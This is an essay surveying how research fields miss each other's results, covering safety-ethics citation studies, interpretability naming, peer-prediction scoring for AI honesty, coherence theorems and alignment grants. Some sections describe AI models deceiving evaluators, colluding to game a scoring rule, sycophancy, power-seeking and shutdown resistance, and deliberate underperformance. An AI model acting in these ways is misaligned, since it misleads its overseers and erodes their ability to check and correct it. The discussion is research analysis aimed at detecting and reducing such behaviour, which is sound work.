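Entropy can't show whether researchers cited the disciplines they needed. A paper that divides its references between statistics and physics scores the same as one that divides them between economics and philosophy. The discipline labels may also be unreliable. Over 80% of citations in web search research are labeled as computational mechanics, a branch of engineering.

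Researchers in other fields cite computer science more often when they use AI. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of works that don't use AI cite any computer science, and that in most fields the share is over 40 percentage points higher among works that use AI. Apart from citations to computer science, the two groups cite outside their own fields about equally often.

Papers that set out to join two fields cite more broadly. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) examined 2,031 papers that combine language processing with social science. About 41% of their in-text citations, or ten per paper, went to work outside computer science and linguistics. But a count like this gives a theorem that a paper relies on the same weight as one it only mentions in the introduction.

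Within AI, two similar papers are weak evidence of duplication. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of one leading conference from 2017 to 2025, argues that preprints spread ideas well before the papers appear there, so similar papers often build on the same predecessor. This argument applies better to new ideas than to old ones. In 2010, for example, van Hasselt overlooked a 17-year-old description of overestimation in Q-learning.

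### Safety and ethics

Several studies compare AI safety, which is mostly about keeping capable systems under control, with AI ethics, which is mostly about fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. Neither field is a good proxy for economics or philosophy. AI ethics, for example, draws on moral philosophy, but also on sociology, law and computer science.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of ties between co-authors fall within one of the two groups. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

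It may look impossible for the overall figure to exceed both of the others. But a tie between the groups counts against each group's own figure and only once in the total. For every 100 ties between the groups, the two group figures imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics:

- Safety: 277 of 377, or 73.5%
- Ethics: 214 of 314, or 68.2%
- Overall: 491 of 591, or 83.1%

Roytburg and Miller's arithmetic is right, but their labels are a problem because they depend on keywords. They scored each paper by counting how many of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords it matched. They used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either field, but sorted the rest by keyword. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list, and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers on how a model reaches its decisions could end up in different groups because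 they use different words. The study therefore partly measures vocabulary, and different terms for the same problem can appear in its results as a divide between the communities.

Co-authors also tend to get the same label automatically, because authors take their labels from their papers. Roytburg and Miller count an author as pure safety or pure ethics only if none of the author's papers has a keyword from the other field. Every paper has at least one keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. The reported ties between the groups must therefore involve some of the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, and the result depends on how the study assigned those authors to a side. Roytburg and Miller tested their 83.1% figure against randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes the automatic agreement between co-authors, so the test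 can't show how much of the figure that agreement explains.

Their abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups, but the detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, so their importance is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics in particular.

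Another of their measures is how many pairs of researchers a short chain of co-authors can connect:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected within five or seven steps than two ethics researchers are. Some of the apparent distance between the groups is therefore distance among ethics researchers. There is probably some real separation too, because 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected within five steps, while 21.5% would be if the group labels were shuffled.

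Even a perfect map of co-authorship would be only indirect evidence about missed results, because people can use a finding without working with whoever found it. Smith and Winkler, for example, knew the oil engineers' work on the winner's curse from reading it.

### How often the two groups mention each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. The 1,775 ethics papers in the study are the complete proceedings of two conferences, which avoids sorting by keyword. The 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored how directly each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas.

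Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Another 21% of the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers refer to it but don't engage with it in any depth. Altogether, they class 95.4% of papers as *disengaged*. Only 59 papers seriously try to connect the two fields' problems, and 32 mainly attack the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't detect intent. Someone who proves a theorem about noisy images may have no reason to discuss ethics. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, such as robustness to inputs designed to fool a system, but none of the 59 connecting papers do.

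The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't come from independent judgments.

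The study is more useful for deciding where to look for missed results. Both fields try to learn what people value. Safety researchers use reward models and inverse reinforcement learning, while ethics researchers look for ways to elicit the values of different groups. Roughly a third of the papers that engage closely with the other field deal with reward modelling, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields that coexist without much exchange may rediscover each other's ideas. Checking whether this has happened would require comparing the two fields' ideas directly.

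Safety researchers seem well connected to one another. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps 200 papers by 1,815 authors, more than 95% of whom belong to a single network. Fewer than 10% of the authors have had more than one affiliation, but they make up over 60% of the top quarter of go-betweens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produce the most papers but collaborate less widely than universities.

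This sample can't show much about isolation from other fields. The students hand-picked the papers to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, so they were unlikely to include an obscure paper that applied contract theory. The papers also have at least nine authors on average, which makes one large network very likely.

When a reader suggested studying citations, the students replied that they had considered it but couldn't find a convincing way to allow for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. A citation may also express either approval or criticism. These difficulties matter less for a narrower question, such as how many alignment papers on one problem, like reward hacking, cite the matching work in economics under any name. Language models could now do most of the reading needed to answer it.

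### Economics and its philosophers

Philosophers of economics have more reason than AI researchers to keep up with economics, but some of them have drifted away from it. Claveau, Hamel-Mottiez and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of JEM*, examined the 618 research articles that the *Journal of Economic Methodology* published between 1994 and 2021. They compared its citations with those in more than 360,000 economics articles:

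| | 1994–2003 | 2004–2013 | 2014–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the journal's citations that go to economics | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| Share of those that would have to move to match economists' own interests | 39% | 44% | 51% |

The second row is half the sum, across specialties, of the differences between the journal's attention and economists' attention. In the last period, two specialties, the history of economics and behavioral economics with game theory, received two-thirds of the journal's attention but less than 15% of economists'. Climate economics, trade and finance barely appeared in the journal. The economics cited in the journal was also aging much faster than the work that economists themselves cite.

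Other outlets for the philosophy of economics changed differently. Their share of citations to economics fell even faster, but the economics they did cite came to resemble what economists cite, so a single average can hide opposite trends.

Claveau and colleagues leave open whether the drift is harmful. Philosophers may have learned which parts of economics raise philosophical problems. If so, a journal's contributors can ignore most of economics and still follow the parts they need. They would probably hear about a new result on biased choices, but perhaps not about one in finance.

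### Whether jargon keeps ideas from spreading

Fields may be far apart partly because outsiders can't follow their vocabulary. Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, tested this on papers from JSTOR, a digital library of journals. They used citations to sort the papers into fields, then compared how often each field used particular phrases. From this they estimated how efficiently a writer in one field could communicate with a reader in another.

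Suppose, as a simplified example, that decision analysts write "optimizer's curse" 90% of the time and "maximization bias" 10% of the time, while machine-learning researchers do the reverse. An efficient code gives common phrases short codewords. The decision analysts' phrases take an average of 0.47 bits each in a code designed for their own usage but 3.0 bits in one designed for machine-learning researchers, which makes communication only 16% as efficient.

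Vilhena and colleagues found that efficiency falls as fields get further apart in the citation network, and that it falls faster in some areas than in others. Jargon divides the ecological sciences sharply, while the social sciences are relatively integrated. However, the calculation would give the same 16% if the two phrases named unrelated problems. Researchers who study different things have good reason to use different words and not to cite each other, so the pattern doesn't show that jargon is the cause.

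Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, connected vocabulary to citations more directly. They analyzed 12 million abstracts from 2000 to 2019, covering 293 subfields, and scored how specific a word t is to a field f:

log(P(t | f) / P(t)) / −log P(t, f).

The score is 1 if the word and the field always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers also used a language model to separate the meanings of common words, so they could detect jingles (the same word used for different things) as well as unfamiliar terms. "Kernel" scores 0.32 in research on operating systems and 0.27 in agronomy, where it is part of a plant. "Bias" has distinct meanings in statistics, electronics, psychology and climate science.

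In nearly every field, papers with more jargon in their abstracts had less influence on other fields. More jargon went with more total citations in some fields and fewer in others. Researchers may therefore lose outside readers without noticing any harm to their reputation in their own field, which would give them little reason to write differently.

This is still a correlation. A very specialized paper may contain a lot of jargon and attract few outsiders because of its topic, in which case plainer wording wouldn't help. A better test would compare the same result published under two names. The papers on the optimizer's curse by Smith and Winkler and by Gelman's group come close, but they differ in authors, journals and examples as well as titles.

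### Old and new names in interpretability

People who study the same neural networks also disagree about names. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what a network computes by examining its internal parts. In 2023 the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued that people who came to interpretability through AI safety formed a small, close-knit community that engaged too little with other research and sometimes reinvented or renamed it. One of his examples was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Machine-learning researchers had long studied a similar problem under the name *entanglement*.

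Researchers who use a new name may still know the old one. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), the best-known paper on superposition, discusses earlier work on disentangling features. It also proposes a specific reason why features get mixed up, which isn't part of the meaning of the older term, "entanglement". Casper's criticism is stronger when applied to remedies, because methods for separating features might help regardless of why the features are mixed.

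The word "mechanistic" has its own history. In a 2024 paper called *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

| Use | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that makes a causal claim about how a network works |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Research by the community that adopted the name |
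| Broad cultural | All interpretability research |

"Mechanistic?" traces the confusion over the term "mechanistic interpretability" to a split between researchers who had been interpreting language models for years and a newer community with close ties to AI safety. In its narrow cultural sense, the term covers only the newer community's work, so two people could run the same experiment and only one of them would be doing mechanistic interpretability. Many in the older group have since accepted the label for their own work.

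One common experiment replaces a value inside a network with the corresponding value from another run to see whether the output changes. Versions of it are called causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention, causal tracing and activation patching. The 2022 paper that introduced causal tracing cited the earlier work on mediation analysis, so the new name didn't come from overlooking that work. Still, a newcomer who searches for only one of the names may miss work published under the others.

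In *debate*, a 2018 proposal for supervising AI, two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges which gave the more useful and truthful information. The proposal doesn't mention formal dialogue games, in which artificial agents make claims, challenge them and concede points under fixed rules, although researchers had studied them for about two decades. Other researchers later used this kind of framework to formalize debate, so the earlier work was relevant, but it is less clear that it would have changed the proposal. Formal rules often decide who wins a dialogue game, whereas the difficulty in debate is that the human judge may be unable to check the arguments of two more capable systems.

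## What happened when results were carried between fields

Hotz and Miller's shortcut made inverse reinforcement learning several times faster. Few other attempts to carry a result between fields have had such a clear outcome. Researchers have had to change some results substantially to fit the new field, and in one well-known case they left out a condition the result depended on.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody can check

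Economists and computer scientists developed *peer prediction* in the early 2000s to get honest reports about things nobody can verify. The method scores each report by how much it helps predict another person's. AI developers have the same problem when a model answers questions that its supervisors can't.

Suppose two AI models look for security flaws in the same programs, and nobody can check their work. Each finds a flaw in 20% of programs. When one finds a flaw, the other does too 40% of the time, but when one finds nothing, the other finds a flaw only 15% of the time. Rewarding the models for agreeing would fail, because when one finds a flaw, the other has probably found nothing, so the first would earn more by reporting nothing.

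Peer prediction instead gives the first model

log [P(second report | first report) / P(second report)].

If both report a flaw, the first model gets log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. If both report nothing, it gets log(0.85/0.8), or 0.06. It loses 0.29 if they disagree. Agreement on a rare report therefore earns much more than agreement on a common one. If the second model is honest, the first can expect these average rewards:

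| What the first model found | Reports a flaw | Reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Nothing | −0.14 | 0.01 |

Honest reporting scores higher in both rows, but only because the other model is honest. If both models always reported a flaw, each would get 0.69 every time until whoever set the probabilities noticed, compared with an average of 0.03 for honest reports. The method also rewards models for reporting what they believe, even if those beliefs are wrong.

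Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models, whose developers had rarely used it. They added a third model, the *expert*, which estimates how likely one model's written answer is before and after reading another's. This lets the method score ordinary text. Standard versions assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still nearly the best policy without that assumption, provided the pool of models and experts is large and varied.

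In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to undo the damage using 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, without the correct answers. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored answers to the questions, and the researchers trained the fine-tuned model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The fine-tuned model regained most of its lost accuracy. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

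The choice of expert matters a great deal, however. Qiu and colleagues also measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Size of the scoring model (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A strong expert can work out the answer itself, so another model's answer helps it little. But with the largest expert, answers that scored higher were less likely to be correct. One suggestion is to choose an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, but this brings back some of the checking that peer prediction was supposed to replace. When at least two of the four models in a group were deceptive, one expert scored the deceptive models higher than the honest ones. This is worrying for AI developers because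 copies of one model may all deceive in the same way.

### Other tests of peer prediction

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used three models to judge a fourth model's answers without retraining any of them. For each pair of judges, they counted how often both approved an answer, how often both rejected it, and how often they disagreed in each direction. The score was the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. A judge that approves everything scores zero, however often the others agree with it. The judges adjusted their verdicts to raise their scores, and the majority verdict counted as the group's answer.

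| Test | Best other method | Best single judge beforehand | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the gains over other methods, which are about 9 to 11 points on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Those methods also took a majority vote, and two weak judges lowered the accuracy of that vote, so the gains over the best single judge are smaller, at 4 and 8 points. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, even the improved score is below what random guessing would get.

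Asking a different question may also make evaluation harder to cheat. In a preregistered study, *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked a language model whether two answers were about the same source, instead of which was better, and tried several ways of manipulating the answers. They measured how often a faithful pair scored above a pair that included a problematic answer, with 0.5 meaning chance. Under attack, their method still scored 0.70 to 0.77, while direct judgments fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

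In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used it to train models not to change their answers to please a user. In place of people, they used 64 responses from one model to the same question. If 70% of the responses were "true" and the typical prediction was 60%, each "true" scored about log(0.7/0.6), or 0.15.

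On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But Mytsyk and colleagues found no significant reduction on these questions in three of the four other models they tried. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers worked slightly better and used about one eightieth of the computation. The new method would therefore be most useful when the correct answers are unknown, although the researchers had to test it on questions with known answers.

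The method improved one model considerably, but perhaps not for the reason economists would give. The theory did a poor job of predicting which versions would work. A variant that makes honesty the best strategy even in small groups failed to reduce sycophancy, while one with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as Prelec's. Rewarding only the predictions cut the share of changed answers by 14 points, though this reward doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues say their analysis can't explain this result, but suggest that the instructions may have helped, since they told the model it would be rewarded for surprisingly common answers.

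Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested a related method of Prelec's that picks whichever answer is more popular than the group predicted. They took 25 samples per question from each of five models. Neither this method nor four other ways of combining answers consistently improved accuracy. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the answer Prelec's method picked was right 80% of the time.

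The models tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them was weak evidence that they were right. Their choices were correlated even when they had to pick a letter after reading a random string of characters. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models is a good way to choose answers to reasoning problems, but attributed this to the models making different mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues combined existing answers and didn't train models to be honest, so their results don't refute peer prediction, but they show that even perfectly honest reports could leave a developer with a shared error.

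Economists have also changed the theory to suit machines. Rewards in training are numbers, so unlike an employer's payments, they cost no money. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if rewards are free and unlimited, a designer can score AI agents' reports about one another in a way that gets the group to carry out any plan it is capable of. The proof requires different types of agent to have different beliefs about the others. They present the result as a theoretical benchmark and report no experiments.

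### Whether capable agents must maximize utility

For about fifteen years, people in AI safety argued that very capable AI systems would act as if they maximized expected utility, and many inferred that such systems would tend to seek power and resist being shut down. They cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that did not behave like an expected utility maximizer could end up worse off by its own standards, with no compensating gain. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem proves this.

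The best-known of the theorems cited is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It proves that someone's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
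- *Independence*: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the gambles are otherwise identical.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Losses and exploitation don't appear in the theorem. Thornley finds similar gaps in the other theorems that people had cited. Dutch book arguments identify agents who will accept bets that are certain to lose, but they restrict only what an agent believes. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

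An agent's preferences can violate completeness even though it always has to choose something. Suppose someone can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't decide, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and their preferences are incomplete.

The usual argument against such gaps is a *money pump*. Someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar even though neither swap went against their preferences. Thornley answers that an agent can follow a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Someone who follows this rule will keep the album. The rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, and if the agent has transitive preferences and can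 foresee the trades, the rule never requires it to act against its preferences.

Some readers objected that "coherence theorems" had always been a loose name for a family of results, each linking a kind of self-defeating behavior to a kind of inconsistency. That may be how people used the term, but it doesn't support the specific claim about maximizing utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the weaker view that coherence is a pressure on agents. Defending that view doesn't require a theorem, though it does require explaining where the pressure comes from.

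*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose the committee will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, the first member gains 3 and the second loses 1, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. If each member vetoes the trade that hurts them, both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either trade, each gains 1 on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such agents will therefore tend to make agreements that complete their preferences.

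In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley answered that this argument covers only one decision rule, in which the committee considers only the current trade. An agent that plans ahead could accept both trades because every member prefers that plan, and still be unable to rank the egg and the album. But an observer who saw only the agent's choices might well be able to describe them with a utility function. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether such a description is enough.

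A utility function that fits a system's past choices probably isn't enough for AI safety, because it may not show what the system would do to avoid being shut down. Thornley has proposed designing systems with a preferential gap between being shut down earlier and later, so that they wouldn't give anything up to change the timing.

The issue would have come up much sooner with a closer reading of economics. Robert Aumann published a theory of utility without completeness in 1962. In 1986 Truman Bewley described decision makers who keep what they have unless a change looks better on every probability estimate they consider reasonable, a rule close to the committee's veto. Philosophers have also discussed the money pump for completeness since at least the 1990s, but they disagree about it. Johan Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality in his 2022 book, and his arguments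 there for the other three conditions assume it.

Reading this work wouldn't have settled how AI systems will behave. Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, whereas AI safety researchers used them to predict what machines will do. Machines' behavior depends on how developers train them, which can't be deduced from a theorem about preferences. The case is close to what Davies called a hidden refutation, although it was barely hidden, since completeness is one of the theorem's stated conditions.

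### Finding known results under other names

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023 because, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved and which had been forgotten. Listing a problem as open on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem, and it found a paper that had already solved the problem. He and Mark Sellke, who worked at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11. In October OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic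 misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

The model found papers that the person who maintained the list had missed, which saved mathematicians from proving the same results again. Some of the criticism understated the value of this. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. Nobody seems to have reported how many searches failed or turned up irrelevant papers, so the episode shows that such searches can work but not how reliably.

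AI tools have since helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved. Some of these reclassifications came from new proofs, so the total doesn't measure search alone. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test problem-solving rather than search. They chose 68 of the 652 problems still listed as open in August 2026 and asked AI systems for computer-checked proofs or disproofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%.

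Other researchers have built search engines that match results by meaning. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) describes one that compares queries with short plain-language summaries of 9.2 million theorems. On searches written by professional mathematicians, it found the right theorem and the right paper substantially more often than existing tools. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar engine, built partly so that mathematicians can check whether a result already exists. *Lean Finder* (2025) searches the library of the proof-checking language Lean, where inconsistent names make theorems hard to find. Users preferred its results in 81.6% of cases, compared with 56.9% for an earlier tool.

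All of these tools search within mathematics, where a theorem usually has a precise statement. Finding a theorem about employment contracts from a question about reward functions is harder, because the search engine has to match the worker's pay to the system's reward. Researchers could test a tool on known duplicates, for example by describing the 2021 theorem on ambiguous rewards in machine learning terms and checking whether the search finds Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper. The test should also include pairs that only look alike, such as scheming and ordinary moral hazard, to check that the tool doesn't match everything. Papers that already point out the connection would have to be removed, because the tool might otherwise repeat them.

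### Fellowships, surveys and grants

Some organizations try to bring researchers from different fields together. Thornley, who posts online as EJT, wrote his criticism of coherence theorems during a philosophy fellowship at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Joint surveys, such as Rawat and Rust's on inferring goals and Halpern and colleagues' on voting theory, let people read about another field's work without first learning its vocabulary.

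The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is much larger, and began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, offers researchers in many disciplines grants that typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) suggests problems for economists to work on.

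UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the results of the first round. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including economics, mathematics and cognitive science. Total funding had reached £27 million by then. One grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris supported their paper with Andrew Koh on AI systems that underperform on purpose.

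These figures show that many people want to work on alignment and that the program can produce research, but not that AI systems are safer or that the research wouldn't have happened anyway. Bergemann and Morris were already leading theorists of mechanism design, and Koh also has a position at Google DeepMind, so they might have written about AI without the grant. A benefit would be easier to show if, for instance, a developer changed how it tests models because of their paper and then caught more deliberate underperformance.

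None of these programs seems to have published an evaluation that compares its participants with similar people who didn't take part. The Alignment Project could probably do this, because 41 shortlisted proposals didn't get a grant. The institute could compare the groups that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, accounting for any that found money elsewhere. It could measure how often alignment researchers outside each group used its results, and whether those researchers' own methods worked better afterward. Counting papers wouldn't be enough, since nearly every funded group will publish something.
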